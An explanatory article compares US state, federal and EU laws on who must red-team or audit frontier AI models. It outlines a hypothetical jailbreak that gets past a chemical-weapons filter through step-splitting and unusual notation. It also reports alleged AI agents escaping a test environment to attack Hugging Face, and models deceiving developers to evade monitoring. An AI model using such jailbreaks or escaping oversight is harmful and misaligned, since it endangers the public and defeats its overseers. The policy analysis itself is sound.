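# Mandated independent red-teaming versus developer self-testing in AI law

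## What red-teaming and auditing are, and who can be made to do them

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do. It is one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit checks a company's practices and records against a stated standard. An auditor can do this without testing the model.

Until recently the companies that develop AI models decided for themselves how much red-teaming and auditing to do and which outsiders to give access. At a workshop in October 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws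 on the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and further bills were pending in Congress and Massachusetts. These laws and bills differ over who must look for a model's dangerous failures: the developer, an outside firm that the developer hires, a verifier licensed by the government, or the government itself.

### One chatbot, examined three ways

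A hypothetical developer is a few weeks from releasing a chatbot. It has published a safety framework, a document describing how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, the developer promises that before any release, staff will measure how well the model can coach a novice through the laboratory work behind a chemical weapon. If the model answers more than 60% of the test questions correctly, the company will add a filter that blocks such help, and a named executive will sign the decision to release.

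The developer's staff first evaluate the model by asking it 400 questions about laboratory procedure, all under the same conditions, and scoring the answers. The model gets 64% right, so the developer adds the filter. This is self-testing because the developer's own staff planned, ran and judged the test, though an outside evaluator could have asked the same questions.

Next, a red team made up of a chemist and a specialist in jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safety training, gets two weeks to beat the filter. The model refuses their plain request. They split it into harmless-looking steps spread over a long conversation, then write the names of the compounds in an unusual notation, and on the ninth day the model gives them a usable procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes both tricks in its 2025 report on third-party assessments.

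The auditor comes months later and asks for the test log, the date the filter went live, and the executive's signature. These are all in order, so the audit report is clean. The flaw that the red team found may still be open, because the auditor checked whether the company had installed the filter it promised in its framework, not whether the filter worked.

What the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation falls between attacking the model and inspecting the paperwork: outsiders check the developer's own tests. They might run the 400 questions again and find that small changes of wording shift the score substantially, or that the marking scheme was faulty. They might object that the questions measure knowledge of textbook chemistry but are a poor measure of anyone's ability to make a weapon. Or they might read the whole argument from test results to release decision and look for weak steps.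 The Forum admits that this last kind of review is limited, because documents show how safeguards ought to work, and reviewers who never use the model cannot see how they work under attack.

### Testing the model or checking the promise

People often use "independent testing" for all of these, and the official terms are not much more precise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that "third-party assessment" covers several related practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" broadly, to include both verifying developers' claims and evaluating their systems against standards, while statutes tend to use it narrowly. Because usage varies, one has to read a law's specific wording to learn whether it requires anyone to test a model.

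Illinois is the best example. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements are to write a safety framework, follow it, keep it up to date and publish certain reports. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the Act sets no maximum level of risk for a model, and the audit clause does not require running the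 model.

A New York bill posted on the State Senate website and referred to committee would create a "third party verifier". Despite its name, this verifier would check only whether a developer complies with its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) distinguishes a "compliance audit", which checks whether the developer followed its framework, from an "assessment", which evaluates whether the framework and the developer's controls are good enough.

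Critics say the compliance audit checks too little. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about New York's law, compares the auditor to a detective who checks only whether a suspect's alibi is self-consistent. The essay calls for outsiders to also repeat the developer's capability tests and attack its safeguards.

Compliance audits still have some advantages over tests. Evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend are very hard to build, as the Center for Democracy and Technology stresses, but an auditor can easily check whether a form was signed. A test also describes one version of a model, while an audit of a company's habits and internal controls bears on how it will handle the next version. However, a compliance audit can be no more useful than the promises it checks. If a developer promised specific tests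 with specific consequences, an auditor can check whether it kept its word, but a developer that promised to "consider appropriate measures" will pass almost whatever it does. The state laws also let a developer change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Why no test proves safety

Testing the model has a limit of its own, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and that testers try *n* uses picked at random. The chance that all *n* come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a freak result, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. How small? The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that survives is the solution of

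(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Three thousand clean trials are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the model answers ten million requests a day, that is up to 10,000 failures a day. A bound of one in a million may still be far too high when the failure is help with a weapon, and establishing it would take three million clean trials, each checked by a person or system able to recognise a failure.

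Even this modest guarantee holds only if the trials resemble actual use, the tested version is the one released, and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Real testing rarely meets these conditions.

Attackers violate the first condition because they search for prompts that work instead of sampling at random. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets past the chatbot's filter. Three thousand random prompts would have about a three-in-a-million chance of including such a prompt, so the testers would almost certainly report no failures. An attacker who studies the filter, adjusts after every refusal and shares findings with other people may find a working prompt in an afternoon. It will then work nearly every time, both for that attacker and for everyone who reads the post sharing it. The 3/*n* bound is correct for the average request but does not cover requests an attacker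 has chosen this way.

Red teams are meant to imitate this kind of search, but a clean result supports no numerical bound because nobody knows what share of the possible attacks the team covered. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that expert teams can miss novel methods and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when a much more varied group of people starts probing the model. A red team can prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, but if its attacks fail, that shows only that these people did not find one with the time and access they had. Whether a model is safe enough is therefore always a judgement, and a law has to specify who makes it.

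### Whom the state laws reach

The three state laws follow one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and their definitions are almost identical in wording. California's came first, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for almost four months to reach that threshold.

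A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have the heavier duties, including the framework and the Illinois audit. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Because the test is revenue, a company with billions from investors and few paying customers could train a very powerful model and stay below the threshold. The federal bill tries to cover such companies by also counting spending. Its "large" tier begins at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development costs, both over three years.

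*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list has three entries:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
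- escape from the control of the developer or user.

These statutes do not treat harm from information as catastrophic if the information is already public in similar form from another source. They also exclude most of the harms reported in the news. A red team that shows a chatbot defaming people, for example, has found a real fault, but not a catastrophic one under these statutes.

The *safety framework*, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The laws specify the topics it must cover, but the developer decides its content.

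### Four ways to assign the work

The least demanding laws let developers do their own testing but require them to publish a summary of it. California has taken this approach, as has New York in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. With each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The text appears to allow a developer to use no outside evaluators, as long as it says so.

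Alternatively, the law can make the developer hire an outsider, whose job varies widely. In Illinois, the outsider will audit the company from January 2028. A provision passed by the Massachusetts Senate would instead have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the two chambers were still negotiating the bill in early December 2026. The House version has no such provision, and the bill dies if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

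A third possibility is a government-approved private verification organisation that judges whether the developer's controls are adequate. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain one, under a licensing system with its own conflict-of-interest rules. The verifier would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which goes far beyond checking paperwork. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that six members of the House introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two committees.

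Finally, the state can do the testing with its own staff, through a public institute such as the UK AI Security Institute. This testing can be voluntary. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI listed partnerships with AI safety institutes among the outside assessments that the company arranges.

Legislators can combine these designs. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to test and publish, and to hire a compliance auditor every year. Developers above a higher threshold would also answer to a licensed verifier.

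### Three questions to put to any mandate

An evaluator whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for next year's contract. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses whether to hire the same auditor again.

An evaluator's access can cover only the model's answers (black-box), its internals as well (white-box), or the company's records and staff. How much access an evaluator needs is partly an empirical question, but views on it also reflect the interests of those involved. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary. Under the federal bill, a verifier could demand unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section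 Summary* (2026). What the public may read is a separate question, since an evaluator with extensive access may have to keep what it sees confidential.

The consequences of a bad result depend on the law. Under the federal bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer of the imaginary chatbot would face no penalty under that clause for what the red team found on the ninth day, because it promised a filter and installed one.

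## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: developers test themselves and publish

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required third-party audits for developers of the most powerful models, along with a mechanism for shutting a model down and liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of researchers for recommendations for a later law. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose motto was "trust but verify". The resulting statute, SB 53, relies heavily on trusting developers and requires rather little verification. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

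### What SB 53 requires, step by step

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are easiest to follow in the order a company meets them. Suppose the imaginary chatbot developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so every clause applies to it.

The developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, what the developer does when a model crosses one, the use of outside assessors, and how the developer handles the risks of using its own models internally. The statute sets no risk thresholds and prescribes no tests, and no agency can reject a framework for being too weak.

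Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, the part outsiders played in them, and whatever else it did to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Nobody has to approve the results, and state officials may first read them on the day the model is released, because the report can come out at the same time.

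Some risks arise before release, when staff use a new model inside the company. The developer sends a summary of any assessment of these risks to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens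 outside a test built to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A self-testing law could hardly work without this ban, because the public sees little except what the developer publishes. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, though the statute gives nobody a specific right to ask for it.

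Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" tier, that cap equals 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

### A developer may report that nobody else looked

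A developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, and its release report must disclose the "extent" of their involvement. Neither clause requires the developer to hire one. The chatbot company could write in its framework that it does not currently use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and will reconsider next year. Its release report could then state that no outside evaluators took part. A court might question whether the framework statement describes an approach to "using third parties", but an extent can be zero, and nothing else in the statute requires outside evaluation. The company would get into trouble only if it lied about its use of evaluators.

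SB 53 nearly required more than self-testing and publication. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a version with much stronger provisions on outsiders, and the committee proposed adding an annual audit. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give what it called a nascent industry of AI auditors time to grow. Here is how that version compares with the law Newsom signed two months later.

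| | July 2025 version, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yearly third-party audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol, from 2030 | None |
| Disclosure about outside testers | How much access they had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |
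| Repeatability | The developer states how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | None |
| Assessments of internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summary sent to the state in confidence |
| Gag clauses | Banned for the developer's employees and for outside firms that it hires for risk work | Banned for the developer's own risk staff |

The loss of the audit is the most visible change, but the one in the disclosure row may matter as much. Under the July text, a reader could have distinguished a tester who spent two days with a chat window and signed away the right to publish from one who spent two months with the model's internals. Under the enacted text, "external experts tested the model before release" would probably be enough for both. The change to the gag clauses also affects what an evaluator can do with a bad result. SB 53 protects employees who take evidence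 of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but it has no matching protection for an outside firm whose contract forbids doing so.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July version, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill.

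### How New York dropped its audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Lawmakers introduced the rewrite on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

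New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, and accounts differ on when. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a requirement that New York "initially passed" and that resembled Illinois's current yearly compliance audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in "earlier drafts and the initial proposal", which leaves open whether it was still in the bill that lawmakers passed in June. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the entire 2025 article with one that has no audit clause. Older summaries may be out of date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the Act's obligations and gives an effective date of 1 July 2027, but the amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

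New York's text copies California's two clauses on outside evaluators almost word for word. The essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a developer can satisfy them equally well with rigorous evaluators or with "cursory tick-box consultants". New York is stricter in other places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. It must also provide quarterly summaries of internal risk unless the state accepts a different schedule.

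New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers each pay a share of its costs. The office can write rules, including additional "reporting or publication requirements". It could perhaps use that power to recover some of what California's July draft contained, for example by making developers disclose how long outside testers had access to a model and what those testers were allowed to publish. The wording covers reporting and publication, so an audit mandate would probably need a new law.

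Hochul's public reason for removing the audit was general. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewrite brought the bill into line with California's law. The NYU Stern Center blames the change on months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence".

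The industry made its clearest case against audits in the later debate in Illinois, where NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that a mandate was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards to audit against. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill.

Hochul's complaint about vagueness is a weak reason for dropping an audit. A vague duty would be hard to audit, but the rewrite made the central duty quite definite by requiring developers to follow their own published frameworks. Compliance with a document is easier to audit than compliance with a general standard of safety. Illinois later enacted both that duty and an audit requirement.

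The trade groups make a better point about the shortage of auditors. California's committee had taken it seriously enough to propose a delay of more than four years. The state was still developing the profession in September 2026, when Newsom signed laws on verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The shortage is a good reason for a late start date but a poor reason to have none, since few firms will train auditors for work that no law requires and no client requests.

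### The case for letting developers test themselves

So far self-testing looks like whatever remained after the lobbying. It has a serious case of its own, and parts of it survive scrutiny.

The developer knows the model best. Its engineers chose the training data, watched earlier versions fail, and know which prompts and tools bring out the model's full ability. An outsider with two weeks and only chat access may report that a model cannot do something that a better-prepared tester could get it to do, and such a false assurance is worse than no test. This is also the official rationale for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise".

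Critics of self-testing usually cite Boeing in reply. The essay on the RAISE Act recounts how the US aviation regulator progressively handed airworthiness certification to Boeing's employees. They presumably understood the aircraft better than any outsider did, but they worked for the company that wanted the certificate. Commercial pressure to certify the 737 MAX without new pilot training contributed to poor scrutiny of a flawed control system, and 346 people died in two crashes.

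This example shows that expertise can fail under pressure, but a few cases chosen because they were disasters cannot show how often it does. Another of the essay's cases, Enron, even counts against its argument. Enron had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also sold it consulting services. Bringing in an outsider does not solve the problem if the outsider has the same reasons to be agreeable.

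Developers can also evaluate a model at intervals during training, stop a run that looks dangerous, and check a system before their own staff start relying on it. Outside testers tend to get access near the end of development. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor who came once a year might not have examined any of them until well after their release.

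However, SB 53 does not require any test during training. The developer sets the timing in its own framework. Developers may also miss warning signs even though they have continuous access to their models. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping their test environment, and that, by the company's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

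Giving more organisations access also raises the risk of leaks. A successful red-team attack may amount to instructions for making a weapon, and stolen weights cannot be recalled. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 2% with one organisation and about 11% with six (1 − 0.98^6). The California Legislature accepted the general concern, finding that reports on incidents and internal risks could threaten public safety if they became public.

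The argument about leaks is strong where testers need the weights or will produce something dangerous, but weak for much ordinary testing. Someone who puts 400 questions to a model through the same interface as a paying customer doesn't need access to the weights. A rule that lets companies withhold dangerous findings will usually let them withhold embarrassing ones too. A company has good reason to black out a recipe for nerve agent, but the public cannot check whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a recipe or a bad score. The risk of leaks justifies choosing outside testers carefully and keeping them few, but it does not justify excluding them altogether.

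Finally, self-testing leaves only the developer answerable, because it has no hired evaluator's approval to point to if a model later causes harm. SB 53's duties also do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

A developer can be held accountable only if someone can find out what it did. The Attorney General has to build a case from documents that the company wrote, and SB 53 mostly penalises faulty documentation and broken commitments. New York's amended text also complicates accountability, because it expressly preserves a developer's right to claim that another person or factor was responsible for a harm.

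Most of these points are about who should run the tests, and on that question they are fairly convincing. It would be foolish to ban the best-informed people from testing or to make them wait for an outside tester. But the complaint that companies grade their own work is about who judges the results and who decides which ones are made public. A developer could run every evaluation itself and still let an outsider read the logs, repeat a sample of the tests and publish a short opinion. Apart from the risk of leaks, little in the case for self-testing counts against that arrangement.

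### The first year

By November 2026, SB 53 had been in force for ten months. Ziosi and colleagues call it "a critical first step" but insist that it should not be the last. They say that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns, and that models have exploited unknown software flaws they found and accessed outside databases without permission. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave basic choices to the state, such as which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

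SB 53 gives government bodies fairly few means of verifying what companies claim, although Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as allowing such verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the law does not empower it to test a model or inspect a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the first year largely matched that prediction.

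The NYU Stern Center found that several companies' frameworks make commitments too vague to audit. Its example is a line about outside evaluators, "we may also solicit external expert input", which doesn't oblige the company to do anything. The release reports are also hard to compare, because California prescribes no format or minimum detail for describing what outside evaluators did. Anyone who wants to know how often companies use them, and for what, has to read system cards one at a time and interpret the prose.

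OpenAI's framework was more specific, which led to an accusation that the company had broken the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assess every new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model is supposed to get a risk tier from one to three in each category, with set safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that contained no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

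OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results, including a "critical" rating for Astra's cyber abilities. The company said the older document was the foundation of its approach and the newer one explained how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

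No court has ruled on the question, but the missing tiers are hard to defend as lawful. If OpenAI never assigned them, it did not follow its framework. If it did assign them, its release reports omit results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. The company's best defence is probably that the older evaluations amount to the same assessment under another name. That argument might work for cyber offence but looks much harder to make for loss of control.

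The episode also shows that the law rewards vague commitments. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told the magazine *Fortune*. The watchdog could not have found a violation by a company that had promised only to consider loss of control where appropriate. The essay on the RAISE Act warns of this incentive. A lawyer advising a developer on next year's framework could reasonably conclude that including tiers is a liability.

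California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, apparently on grounds other than SB 53. He had subpoenaed the company at the end of September over the Hugging Face attack, while his office continued to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims in California can be based on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may yet play a part, but its own penalty clause seems to be untested.

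Incident reporting has produced little that the public can read, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack met the threshold for a report, and that much of what is known about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

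Employees may have to disclose the rest. SB 53 requires every large developer to run an internal channel through which its risk staff can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and the company must tell them each month what it is doing about the report. Staff can also report directly to the Attorney General, who will produce anonymised summaries of such reports each year from 2027.

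## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: outside evaluators, with exceptions

A developer can comply with California's law while reporting that nobody outside the company tested its model. This is much harder in the European Union, mostly because of the voluntary Code of Practice rather than the AI Act itself.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office. The heaviest duties fall on providers (the Act's word for developers) of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state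 laws.

Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The article does not specify who must do the testing. One of the Act's explanatory recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider that did all its testing in-house could reasonably argue that it had complied.

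### When the Code requires an outsider

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, goes further. Independent experts drafted it, and one of its three chapters covers systemic risk. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

Suppose the imaginary chatbot developer has signed the Code. Before it puts a new model on the EU market, it must assess at least the four dangers that OpenAI's framework also lists: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The developer runs its own evaluations for each danger, and Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires it to have qualified, independent outsiders run evaluations too. This duty applies to each danger separately, so having chemists test for chemical weapons risks would not satisfy it for cyberattacks.

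These outside evaluators must test the model, whereas the Illinois auditor can work entirely from records. Their evaluations must meet the same standards as the developer's own. Testers should draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and should try to break its safeguards. The Code sets no minimum number of evaluators or tests, so one competent firm per risk would probably be enough. The duty applies again when the developer has to redo its assessment, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do.

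There are two exceptions. The developer needs no outside evaluator for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The reference can be a model that has completed the full assessment, with a report filed at the AI Office, or simply one that was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know the reference model's design and behaviour well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

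- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk;
- nothing else known about it suggests a materially higher risk.

The developer may disregard minor gains in ability if they do not materially increase the risk.

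The other exception applies when a developer looked for a qualified outside evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. The developer may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must count the missing evidence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### What evaluators may see and publish

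The Code also gives outside evaluators a role after release, on somewhat different terms.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The developer, using criteria that it publishes |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activity and raw outputs, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards | Free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards |
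| Time | Enough to do the work competently; 20 business days or more suits most risks and methods | No set period |
| Publication | Subject to confidentiality obligations | The developer can normally delay it by no more than 30 business days |
| Exceptions | A similarly safe model, or a failed search | A similarly safe model |

Evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a chatbot refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer, and a jailbreak could bypass those safeguards. Before release, evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering help. The developer may not store or analyse what evaluators type, or what the model answers, without their express permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train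 the next version to pass.

This is far more generous than the "minimum information necessary" that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But the words "as appropriate" qualify much of the list, and the developer initially decides what is appropriate.

Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker protections for publishing their results, even though a bad result would matter most then. Developers promise not to retaliate against researchers who test a model already on sale and publish their findings, so long as the researchers follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Pre-release evaluators get no comparable promise. They control publication only as far as their confidentiality obligations allow, and the developer can write those obligations into the contract. The AI Office should still learn of a bad result, because the developer's confidential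 Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, but the public may get only a high-level summary.

Evaluators also cannot stop a release. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and decides whether to proceed. Its Model Report must explain whether and how the outside evaluators' findings influenced that decision, so a company that overrode a worrying finding would have to justify the decision to the regulator in writing. This requirement is a real deterrent, but a weaker one than a veto.

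### How independent is independent?

The Code's glossary defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its affiliates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

The developer still picks the evaluator and will usually pay it. The definition rules out dependence, but a fee alone may not count as dependence. A university laboratory that gets 2% of its budget from one developer is fairly clearly independent and a start-up that gets 60% of its revenue that way is fairly clearly not, but the glossary gives no figure for the cases in between. It also does not clearly address a firm that tests for four rival developers and could lose all of them if it became known as harsh.

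The AI Office is trying to make the standard more precise. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The AI Office says its views may still change. If it adopts such a score, developers will have less freedom to decide who counts as qualified.

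### Why a voluntary code carries legal weight

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until official technical standards exist. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission suggests that non-signers compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

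Signing the code also has practical benefits. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting fines.

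In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one containing the duty to use outside evaluators. Many of the other signatories probably have no model powerful enough for that chapter to apply. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide would have such models.

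Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and the later list includes none of the well-known Chinese developers.

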